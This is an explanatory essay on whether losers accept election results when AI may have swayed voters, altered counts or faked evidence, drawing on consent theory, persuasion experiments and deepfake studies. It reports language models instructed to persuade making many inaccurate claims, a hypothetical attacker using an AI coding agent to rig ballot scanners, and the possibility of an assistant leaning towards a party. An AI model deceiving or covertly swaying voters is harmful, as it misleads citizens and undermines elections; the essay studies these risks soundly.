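# Losers' Consent in Elections That AI Might Have Manipulated

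## Why elections depend on losers accepting defeat

Losers' consent is the willingness of defeated candidates and their voters to accept an election result as binding, even if they dislike it. *Accepting the Election Outcome* (Nadeau and Blais, 1993) used the term, and in 2005 Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug made it the title of a book on winners and losers in 33 European democracies. The book's premise is that democratic procedures last only if the losing side accepts the decision, and *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?* (Blais, Bol and Plescia, 2026) still builds on that premise. Losers gave the political system less support than winners on every measure, according to *Losers' Consent*, a project summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

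Losers' acceptance of defeat is less automatic than it looks from inside a settled democracy. In *Democracy*, a set of lecture slides, Przeworski (2024) counted 555 elections and 320 coups that led to a change of power since the Second World War. The habit of accepting defeat is not secure in older democracies either. Donovan and Bowler (2026), in *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections*, write that losers are usually expected to concede and compete in the next election, but that supporters of defeated presidents turned to violence in the United States in 2021 and Brazil in 2023.

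Israel's Likud party called the October 2026 election "stolen" when results gave its bloc 53 of 120 seats (PBS News, *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority*, 2026). In the United States, Donald Trump said on the night of the 2026 midterms that he was willing to accept his party's loss of Congress. Six days later he asked whether anybody believed the election was honest, but offered no evidence that it was not (AFP, *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*, 2026).

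Politicians made such claims long before AI, but AI adds new reasons for doubt, some sound and some not. It can write and voice campaign messages in bulk, find weaknesses in software, and produce footage of events that never happened. A losing party can suspect any of this without proof, and its consent depends on what it suspects as well as on what happened. Perceived legitimacy, meaning people's belief that an election was fair and its result binding, can therefore be low after a clean election or high after a crooked one.

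### Obeying a result, believing it and liking it

People use "accepting the result" to mean obeying it, believing that the election was fair, or being pleased with it. Brazil's presidential runoff of October 2026 shows that a losing side can do one of these without the others. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Flávio Bolsonaro by 51.79 percent to 48.21. Bolsonaro refused to concede that night and said he would seek to annul the vote. He objected to a court order that had extended voting by two hours after heavy rain and transport stoppages, but only at polling stations that were still open. According to Xinhua's *Flavio Bolsonaro drops bid to annul Brazil's presidential runoff* (2026), which drew on Brazilian press reports, his allies and lawyers talked him out of it by arguing that the challenge had little legal basis. His party recognised the result the next day, but Bolsonaro went on calling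 Lula's campaign an unprecedented abuse of power and planned to ask the courts to disqualify the winning ticket.

So the party obeyed a result that its candidate neither liked nor thought fair. The planned lawsuit does not change that, because a loser who goes to court is still working within the rules as long as he abides by the ruling.

Stacey Abrams refused to concede after losing the 2018 race for governor of Georgia, saying, "Concession means to say that the process was fair." Her definition combines obeying the result with believing it was fair, so an honest loser who doubts the process can never concede. Hillary Clinton separated the two after 2016, acknowledging that Trump was president while questioning his legitimacy. The think tank R Street considers both cases harmful, arguing that a leader's doubts give voters permission to deny the winner's legitimacy too. That is a fair worry,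 but it concerns future obedience rather than whether the loser is obeying now.

For decades, survey researchers mostly measured losers' consent by asking people how satisfied they were with democracy, which is closer to liking an outcome than to abiding by it. Blais and colleagues object that a citizen can be dissatisfied without wanting to contest the outcome. When they showed 5,370 Germans invented election results, respondents rated 55 percent of the results below the midpoint for acceptability but leaned towards protest against only 23 percent. Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, likewise study support for norms of restraint and consent separately from satisfaction.

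Losers' consent, as defined above, requires losers to obey but not to be pleased. It is harder to say whether that consent can last long without belief that elections are fair, but the best-known theory of why losers obey helps to address the question.

### Why a self-interested loser would comply

Przeworski defines democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections." The political science site Good Authority traces the argument behind this definition to the opening chapter of his 1991 book *Democracy and the Market*. The puzzle is why losers, especially a government that commands an army, would hand over power because of a vote count when there is no outside enforcer to make them.

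Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* simplifies the problem by replacing the election with a coin toss that decides whether the incumbent stays in office. The winner takes the larger share of whatever the state can distribute, the loser takes the rest, and the winner must toss the coin again when the term ends. Because voters have no say, no one can claim that the result expresses the people's will or rewards good government. The loser may still comply, because a loser with a good enough chance of winning later tosses does better by waiting, even if rebelling might bring more today. The winner faces a similar choice between eventually leaving office peacefully and provoking a fight by staying. If both sides prefer to continue, the arrangement holds even if neither is virtuous.

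A simplified condition captures the loser's side of this. The loser accepts defeat if

v_L + d × p × v_W ≥ q × v_W − c

Here v_L is the value of being in opposition and v_W is the value of holding power. The discount d, a number below 1, reflects how much less the future counts than the present. p is the chance of winning next time, q is the chance that a revolt succeeds, and c is the loss from revolting. The left side is the value of accepting defeat, and the right side is the value of revolting.

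With v_L = 20, v_W = 100, d = 0.9, q = 0.6 and c = 20, revolt is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40. If the loser has an even chance of winning the next election (p = 0.5), accepting defeat is worth 20 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 65, so the loser accepts. If p is only 0.1, accepting is worth 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 29, so the loser revolts. The loser accepts defeat only if p is above about 0.22.

The loser's weapons, patience and comfort in opposition are the same in both cases. Only p differs, and p is a belief. Suppose a party would win half of all fair contests but fears that someone will fix the next count so that it cannot win. If it thinks the probability of this is r, its p is 0.5 × (1 − r). Revolt becomes the better bet once r passes roughly 0.56, even if nobody fixes the count.

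The condition covers only the next election and only one side. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models Przeworski's idea as a repeated contest between two parties, in which fighting destroys a share α of everything they could divide from then on. Both parties comply if one party's chance of winning each election lies between (1 − α)q and (1 − α)q + α, where q is that party's chance of taking power by force. Suppose q is again 0.6 and fighting would destroy a fifth of what there is to divide. The party then complies if it expects to win at least 48 percent of elections, and its rival complies as long as that figure stays below 68 percent. The width of this range equals α, so where a seizure of power would be quick and destroy little, even small doubts about future elections can lead one side to stop complying.

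Fearon also raises a serious objection to the theory. If elections only allocate turns in office, the parties would do better to toss a coin weighted to match their strength in a fight. The theory doesn't explain why they would involve voters at all. Fearon answers that elections make public what citizens privately know about a ruler's performance and help them act together against a ruler who refuses to leave.

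Przeworski gives a different answer. He describes voting as "flexing muscles", because the result shows the losers roughly how many people they would be up against. He concedes that votes are a poor measure of fighting strength once professionals fight wars, but they still show who would mutiny and over what. If he is right, doubts about the count weaken losers' consent in two ways. A party that thinks the tally is false expects to lose the next election too, and it has no reason to believe that the other side outnumbers it. In the worked example, a loser with p = 0.3 accepts defeat because accepting is worth 47 and revolting 40. If it stops trusting the number that showed it to be the smaller side, and so raises its estimate of q from 0.6 to 0.7, revolting is worth 50 and it no longer accepts defeat.

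The theory fits the record of real democracies moderately well. In the data that Przeworski cites from the 1990s, democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. One would expect both patterns if losers comply because they hope for a turn in power. But income mattered far more than either, and no democracy in those data had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. A natural reading is that losers in rich countries have more to lose by fighting (a higher v_L and a higher c), which would let them accept a lower p. This offers some reassurance to wealthy democracies, but correlations that end in the 1990s cannot show how much doubt about its elections such a country can withstand.

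On a rival account, losers comply because they feel bound by the process. Nadeau and Blais set out the common scholarly view that support for the regime after an election depends on a widespread belief that the contest ended legitimately. Przeworski argues in *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* that self-interest is enough to explain compliance and that cultural explanations are unlikely to be right. On either account, losers become less willing to accept defeat if they believe elections are rigged. The accounts differ over a loser who feels cheated this time but trusts the next election. Self-interest gives that loser a reason to wait, but a sense of duty does not, because the duty depended on the election being fair.

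Losers have more reason to accept defeat if they think they can win later, and American Democrats after 2000 are close to a test case. Przeworski (2024) recalls in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that the 2000 election was a disaster for many of them. The 2004 election was worse, but they could look forward to 2008, which they won. The same logic can also make parties less willing to accept defeat. Good Authority argues that if one party tries to overturn a result on a false claim of fraud, its opponents will reasonably guess that they could never win again once that party regained power. They then become less willing to play by the rules, which lowers the first party's confidence in turn.

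### Three ways AI could touch a result

A party that blames AI for its defeat may mean any of several things, and warnings tend to group these together. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) summarizes what experts feared ahead of the 2024 US election as "deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud". (A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.) These problems need separate treatment because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

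Manipulation of voters means using deceptive or covert means to change how or whether people vote, while officials count their ballots correctly. For example, on the last weekend of a campaign, an AI system might phone 30,000 supporters of one candidate in the cloned voice of the county clerk and tell them that their polling place has moved. If 3,000 of them never vote as a result and the candidate loses by 1,000 votes, even a careful recount would produce the same margin, because those 3,000 people cast no ballots. A fast correction before polls close could help, as could a law that deters such calls. Afterwards, only a court could order a new vote, and it would first have to judge how many votes the candidate lost because of the calls.

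Benjamin Netanyahu made a complaint of this type in October 2026, though it concerned money rather than AI. PTI's *Netanyahu Calls Suspected Election Fraud an ‘Earthquake’, Cites CEC* (2026) reports his allegation that foreign entities had interfered and bribed voters to support Arab-led parties. Ravid (2026) reports in *After losing his majority, Netanyahu tries to delegitimize election results* that the head of a domestic security agency saw no reason to question Arab votes. A recount would not show who is right.

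Manipulating the count means changing the recorded result so that it no longer matches the ballots cast. Suppose 500,000 people vote on paper and candidate A beats B by 255,000 to 245,000. An attacker has used an AI coding agent to plant a fault in the scanners that gives one in every fifty of A's votes to B. The machines report a win for B, by 250,100 to 249,900. No voter was deceived, so rules on campaigning would not help. The remedy is for people to check the paper ballots against the machines' totals. Without paper, or some other record that the software cannot alter, they would have nothing to check the totals against.

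After the midterms, Trump posted "It's all about the machines", a claim about the vote count. Machines do sometimes fail. When a ballot scanner malfunctioned in Westchester County, New York, on Election Day, baseless theories about a plot against Republican voters followed, although nothing indicated that anyone had caused the fault deliberately, according to AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). Claims like these can be checked, but checking them does not always change people's minds. After Trump's defeat in 2020, Arizona lawmakers pursued an audit in Maricopa County that found no evidence of fraud. Six years later, a county official in the state was still telling fellow Republicans that election denialism had to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results*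 (2026).

Fabricated evidence consists of fake recordings, documents or data about how officials ran or counted an election. Suppose an election is clean and accurately counted, but the following night an AI-made video spreads of election workers appearing to carry boxes of pre-marked ballots into a counting hall, and half the country comes to believe the winner actually lost. Checking the paper ballots against the totals will not rebut the video, because the alleged fraud is in the ballots themselves. Officials need to show where the recording came from, or produce genuine footage and custody records for the same room on the night supposedly shown.

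On the day of the 2026 midterms, a social media post similar to that video, but cruder, claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, all marked for Democrats. Users reshared it almost 10,000 times. The FBI told a reporter that it had carried out no election-related search. The post came from a comedy account, and its pictures showed vehicles bearing the name of the FBI's Atlanta office and ballots from San Francisco, according to CCTV News' *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. A serious forger with a current image generator would have put the right city on the vehicles.

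The distinction also affects the loser's calculation. Both parties can usually buy the same campaign tools, so a party beaten by AI-made persuasion may hope to do the same next time, and its p need not fall much. Tampering with the count can reduce p almost to zero, because whoever controls the machines may go on controlling them. Fabricated evidence doesn't change the real p, but it lowers the loser's estimate of it. With the numbers used earlier, a party that comes to believe its chance is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 gives up a position worth 65 for a revolt worth 40.

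## How many votes AI-made campaigning moves

A party that blames AI-made campaigning for its defeat is claiming that the campaigning switched enough votes to change the winner. Suppose 5 million people vote and the winner finishes 50,000 votes ahead. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 25,000 switches would erase the lead. If the AI-made campaign reached 500,000 people, it had to switch a net 5 percent of them. The figure is net because some voters react against a message and move the other way.

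For a message to change votes, a campaign has to make it and pay to put it in front of people, who then have to give it their attention. Some of them have to change their minds by enough to alter their choice, and the change has to last until they vote. AI has made producing messages very cheap. But most of the new research is on people who are already attentive, and the effects on actual votes are a good deal smaller than the large effects it reports.

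### What campaigns bought in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track US political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 election cycle. In 2026 it had found about $20 million by May, just under $80 million across 164 ads by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and $137 million by mid-October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). After the election, Deck (2026) put the figure at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism institute Poynter.

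That is a steep rise from almost nothing, but it is still a small share of ad spending. Spending on all ads for the cycle had passed $7 billion before the last weekend of campaigning, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). The AI-made ads counted so far therefore made up less than 3% of the total.

The true share must be higher. The project's staff search for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for AI visuals, so they miss any ad that hides its AI well. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that they had found 220 ads in 34 states by mid-October, and that only 27 percent of those carried a disclaimer. Only 30 states require one in any form. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and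 Franz (2026), who both help direct the project, also point to the patchwork of state laws. The count also leaves out AI used behind the scenes, such as a chatbot that writes the script for an ordinary-looking ad. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, 83 percent used AI tools at work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

Republican advertisers paid for 81 percent of the 220 ads and Democrats for 12 percent. Deck puts the Republican share at 90 percent after the election. Republicans then lost Congress. Nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the ads, so the loss doesn't prove that they failed. But Republicans would have trouble blaming AI-made advertising for their loss, since they bought most of it.

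### What ordinary advertising does to votes

Nearly all of that money bought one-way messages on television and online. AI changes how a campaign makes such an ad, but it is less obvious why it would change the ad's effect on viewers. Evidence on ordinary campaign ads is therefore the natural place to start, and it suggests that they have little effect.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) cite a 2017 review by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who pooled 40 field experiments. In these experiments, researchers randomly chose which real voters a campaign would contact, then compared those voters with the rest. The average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman added nine experiments of their own, and the average effect was again zero.

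In a larger experiment, an eight-month social media campaign showed ads to 2 million voters whom its organisers considered persuadable. It produced small differences in turnout, which the researchers described as "much smaller than pundits and media commentators often assume". Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Candidate favourability, turnout and perceived legitimacy did not measurably change.

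Some ads may have won votes even though the average effect across 49 experiments was zero. Experiments are usually too small to distinguish an effect of one voter in a thousand from no effect, which is why detecting the turnout differences took 2 million people. An effect that small would not change the result of most races, but it could decide a very close one.

Several things limit how many votes AI-made campaigning moves. Many voters chose a party early in life and filter political news through that choice. Opposing campaigns advertise too. And people already see far more messages than they can attend to, so a campaign that can make a thousand ads for the price of ten still has to compete for the same few minutes of a voter's time. Cheaper production helps most where its cost was the obstacle, which was rarely the case in Senate races but may be for a county candidate who could never afford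 a film crew.

Deepfakes may be an exception. A clip of a candidate appearing to confess to a crime gives viewers a false fact about the candidate, whereas an ordinary attack ad often repeats what they have already heard. The Wesleyan count includes deepfakes but does not separate them from AI-made scenery and cartoons, so it can't be used to estimate how often voters saw one. A deepfake could also lose votes for its sponsor. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But voters who disapprove of deepfakes in a survey may still be fooled by one, or may recognize one and still vote for the candidate it was meant to help, so the figure is weak evidence of how many votes a deepfake gains or loses.

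### What a conversation with a chatbot can change

The strongest case for large effects comes from experiments in which people converse with AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that researchers had instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

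On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved it by nearly 12 points. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The experiments varied how the models tried to persuade people. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which most warnings about AI and elections mention, added less than half a point on average and always less than one point. Telling the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence helped far more. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

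Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a cheap second model that scored a dozen possible replies at each turn and picked the one most likely to persuade. With it, an open model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, level with an earlier GPT-4o. A minor party or a foreign troll farm could afford this setup.

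Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions that combined every factor that made the models more persuasive, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points and nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. But the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up its evidence, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. So if a losing party showed that the winner's chatbot had lied to voters, it would not have shown that the lies won any votes.

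These findings concern opinions on policy. For their first experiment, the researchers picked issues with moderate public support so that opinion had room to move. Opinions of presidential candidates are usually more fixed. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change opinions of candidates. People were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. Lin and colleagues report that the AI changed candidate preference by more than video ads typically do, so the effect extends beyond questions on which people have barely formed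 a view.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. The experiments could understate the effect, because people who expect persuasion may resist it, or overstate it, because participants read every message, which few people do with campaign texts. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also warned that a model's information may be more complete or more accurate on one side of a question than on the other, so it may spread errors unevenly even when instructed to be truthful. Two rival campaigns using the same chatbot might therefore differ in how accurate their messages are.

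More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive. So a campaign can now give every voter a better arguer than any volunteer it could recruit, at least in writing and if the voter writes back.

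### When voters think the chatbot takes sides

The participants in these experiments had little reason to see the chatbot as a political opponent. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how people respond when they do see it that way. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control delivers the benefits its supporters promise or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of the belief.

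Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models have biases which their makers try to correct. Two other groups read that ChatGPT was trained on data skewed towards the party they opposed, and the stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale after the blank screen, but by only 0.86 after the strong warning. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent, with a margin of error from 16 to 40 percent. After the blank screen, 34 percent of people abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22 percent after the strong warning.

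People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they had begun to treat the conversation as a partisan fight.

The true loss may be larger than 28 percent. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared beliefs before and after the chat, and everyone in the study started out holding the belief. Because answers fluctuate, some people would have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounts for part of the 1.20 points, the 0.34-point drop is a larger share of the remainder. The experiment also did not ask about candidates, and people may be more or less attached to a candidate than to a view about trade deficits.

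A campaign's own chatbot would have this handicap if it disclosed who was paying for it. The campaign could easily avoid the handicap by hiding its sponsorship, but it would then be manipulating voters. Parties also have a simple defence against chatbots, which is to tell their supporters that the chatbots belong to the other side, whether or not this is true. They can expect this to weaken the effect of the chatbots' arguments.

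### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

In two studies, most of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI had faded after about a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first experiment again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. Those are respectable figures for a nine-minute chat, but campaigns would still do best to talk to people in the last few days before an election, when everyone else is also trying to reach them.

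The survey setting accounts for much of the size of these effects. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by the same AI instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o, a gain of 2.9 points, and 52 percent more persuasive for GPT-4.5, a gain of 3.6. The messages alone therefore moved opinion by about 7 points. Yet field experiments with leaflets, ads and doorstep visits find an average effect of zero on vote choice. A 200-word message is not much different from a leaflet, so most of the gap between 7 and zero must come from other differences. Survey participants read what is in front of them, nobody argues the opposite case, they answer minutes later, and the question is about a policy rather than a vote. If those differences can reduce 7 points to nearly nothing, they could also reduce 10 or 12 points to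 very little.

People can move on an opinion scale without changing their vote. Someone whose liking for a candidate rises from 10 to 25 out of 100 still votes against that candidate. A shift of that size can change the votes only of people who started near the middle.

To see how this affects the race with a 50,000-vote margin, suppose that preference between the two candidates runs from 0 to 100 and that people vote for the challenger once they pass 50. Suppose also that a fifth of voters are spread evenly between 30 and 70, and the rest are near the ends. Shifting everyone's preference by one point then moves 0.5 percent of voters across the 50 mark. These numbers are invented, and a bitterly divided country may have fewer voters in the middle.

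Suppose the challenger now has a chatbot that moves opponents by 15.2 points, the average Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed. If all 500,000 people the campaign reaches have a full conversation with it the night before the election, 7.6 percent of them switch. Those 38,000 votes are enough for the challenger to win.

But suppose that only one in ten replies and keeps talking. The campaign then gains 3,800 votes. If the conversations happen a month before the election and 40 percent of the effect lasts, it gains 1,520. If the other party has also warned its supporters that the bot is biased, and the warning reduces the effect by 28 percent, as it did for economic beliefs, the gain falls to about 1,100. Even if the campaign offered the chatbot to all 5 million voters, with the same one-in-ten response a month ahead and no warning, it would gain only 15,200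 of the 25,000 votes it needed.

The example is biased in the chatbot's favour because it applies an effect measured on policy questions to a choice of candidate and leaves out the incumbent's own chatbot. The result depends most on the share of people who talk to the chatbot. The campaign falls far short if one in ten do, but it would gain just over 25,000 votes if two in three did so on the last night. Hackenburg and colleagues say that people's attention is perhaps the most important limit on how far their results apply outside the survey, since nobody knows how many people will choose to sit through a demanding political argument with a machine.

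Whether AI-made campaigning could change an election's result depends as much on the margin as on the method. For an election with 5 million voters, the table shows the net share of people reached who would have to switch their votes to erase a lead.

| Winner's lead | Switches needed | 500,000 reached | 2.5 million reached | All 5 million reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 votes | 25,000 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
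| 5,000 votes | 2,500 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 500 votes | 250 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

An effect of one voter in a thousand, too small for most field experiments to detect, would overturn a 5,000-vote lead if the campaign reached half the electorate, but would fall far short of overturning a lead of 50,000. A candidate who loses by 500 votes and blames an AI-made ad may well be right, but almost anything could have decided an election that close, including a rainstorm or a misprinted leaflet.

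When a message keeps a supporter at home, the candidate loses one vote and the opponent gains none, so 50,000 supporters have to stay home to erase a 50,000-vote lead. But a fake call about a moved polling place doesn't have to change anyone's opinion; it only has to fool people for a day. Experiments on persuasion are therefore a poor guide to how well such calls keep people from voting.

### Whether the older evidence still applies

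Simon and Altay think that fears about AI and elections repeat a familiar panic about new technology. They point out that the effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not occur, and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more. They argue that mass persuasion was already hard before AI, for reasons to do with voters rather than message quality. Advertisers of ordinary goods have the same trouble. In research that Simon and Altay cite, spending 1 percent more on advertising typically raised sales by about 0.1 percent.

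The argument from 2024 is weaker than it looks, because the Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 worth of AI-made ads in that US election cycle, when campaigns spent billions. So few ads could hardly have swung a US election, but that is little evidence of what happens when campaigns spend more than 3,000 times as much on them. The argument from human psychology does not depend on 2024 and is harder to answer.

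Those who think the older experiments are now a poor guide can reply that no campaign in them had anything like a chatbot. Unlike a thirty-second television ad, a chatbot can answer every objection a voter raises. It can draw on more facts than a champion debater and talk with a million people at once. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

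But campaigns have always had conversations with voters, on doorsteps and by telephone. Kalla and Broockman's nine experiments tested this kind of personal contact, and its average effect in general elections was still zero. Two-way conversation alone is therefore not enough to move votes. An AI would have to argue much better than human canvassers or hold people's attention much longer. In experiments, AI does argue better than people. But a text from an unknown number is easier to ignore than a canvasser, because closing the door on someone feels rude.

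The case for large effects is stronger when voters start the conversation. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and these conversations can shift their views, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also notes. Nobody has to pay for their attention. If one of these assistants leaned towards a party, by design or by accident, its reach would be close to the right-hand column of the table, where overturning even a lead of 50,000 votes requires only one voter in 200 to switch. The losing party could match an ad campaign at the next election, but it could not match this lean, because the two sides cannot both own the assistant that half the country uses.

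An assistant could have such a lean, but the experiments don't show that any does. They used models instructed to persuade, while a person who asks a chatbot where to vote or what a tax plan contains will usually get a much less pointed reply. An experiment could settle the matter by randomly varying what a widely used assistant tells people during a real campaign and then tracking how they vote, but an ethics board would be very unlikely to allow it.

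Simon and Altay make the stronger case about the AI-made ads that campaigns bought in 2026. No evidence suggests that such ads can sway even 1 percent of the people who see them, let alone 5 percent, so a party that loses by a full percentage point has no good reason to think the ads caused its defeat. The effect of conversations with chatbots is less certain. Under good conditions it is large enough to decide elections, but it is unclear how often those conditions occur outside a paid survey.

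Losing voters are unlikely to do this arithmetic. Simon and Altay describe the third-person effect, a well-documented tendency for people to think that propaganda sways others far more than it sways them. A voter who ignored a dozen AI-made ads can still believe that the ads fooled the neighbours. Many people can therefore be sure that AI swung an election even though hardly any of them would say that it changed their own vote.

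## How awareness of AI fakes affects trust in elections

AI can damage an election's perceived legitimacy without changing any votes. Suppose a party loses a clean, correctly counted election by two points. One of its supporters sees genuine footage of an orderly count and dismisses it because anyone could have faked it with AI. Another trusts the count but thinks deepfakes tricked many people into voting for the other party. A third remembers officials' repeated warnings about AI interference before the election and takes them as proof that it happened.

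Researchers have studied versions of all these reactions but have rarely asked people about the vote count. Someone can distrust every video on social media and think every campaign lies, but still believe that poll workers counted the ballots correctly. Most of the evidence concerns trust in media or satisfaction with democracy in general, so it is only indirect evidence of whether losers would accept a result.

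### How worried people are

In a survey of 1,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 83 percent expressed some concern about the spread of AI-generated misinformation during the race. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center poll from summer 2024 in which Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI's impact on the campaign.

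Their own survey of 1,199 Americans in April 2024 covered fifteen ways campaigns use AI. They sort these into campaign operations (such as transcription or deciding where to spend resources), voter outreach (such as testing messages and targeting voters) and deception (such as deepfakes, deceptive robocalls and bots that pose as ordinary citizens). Deception worried people most. Some 72 percent worried about deepfakes that attack an opponent, and 76 percent about fake citizens on social media. About seven in ten thought each of these broke the norms of campaigning.

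But 54 percent also worried about campaigns using AI for transcription, which is unlikely to mislead voters. Part of the fear therefore seems to be about any use of AI in politics. A losing voter who feels that way may doubt the result just because the winner used AI, even with no sign of deception.

News coverage probably adds to the worry. Jungherr and colleagues analysed 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections and found that 64 percent dealt with deception and fewer than 9 percent with operations or outreach. All of these surveys came before the 2026 midterms, when campaigns first bought AI-made ads in bulk. Since then, worry may have grown, or it may have faded as people got used to such ads.

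### Doubting genuine recordings

Early experiments on deepfakes and doubt are now mostly of historical interest because their videos were much cruder than those anyone can make today. In a study that Vaccari and Chadwick published in 2020, 2,005 people in Britain watched a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Some saw only the faked speech, while others saw the full video, which reveals that a comedian is supplying the voice. About one in six believed that Obama had really said it, whichever version they watched. But 35 to 37 percent of those who saw only the fake were unsure, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure trusted political news on social media less. Everyone in the study watched some version of the video, so the results can't show how unsure people would have been without it.

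Warning people about deepfakes can make them doubt real videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,925 Americans a genuine clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Half of them saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24 to 35 percent. It also lowered by 14 percentage points the share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

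In a companion experiment with 1,396 people, some watched a real video of an actor playing a politician and others watched a deepfake of the same speech. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and of the real video by 0.73. It did not make people any better at telling the two apart.

The participants read the warning directly above the clip, but most voters would hear about deepfakes on the news days or weeks before seeing a doubtful video. Ternovski and colleagues tested only one alarmist wording and caution against assuming that all information about deepfakes has this effect. Other approaches may well do better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes.

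Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, studied why people doubt a recording by analysing what 601 people wrote after watching one of three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In one, she called for the parties to come closer together, as she had done in real life. People who distrusted that video mostly said that Pelosi was insincere. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents, and people also questioned whether the footage was authentic. Viewers seem to start examining the footage when the words don't fit the speaker. If that carries over to elections, a voter who is already sure of fraud will find footage of an honest count implausible and look for signs of fakery.

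Voters in 2026 had better reasons for doubt than the participants in the early experiments. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a video in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appears to read his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, but the National Republican Senatorial Committee had made the video with AI and labelled it in tiny letters in the corner.

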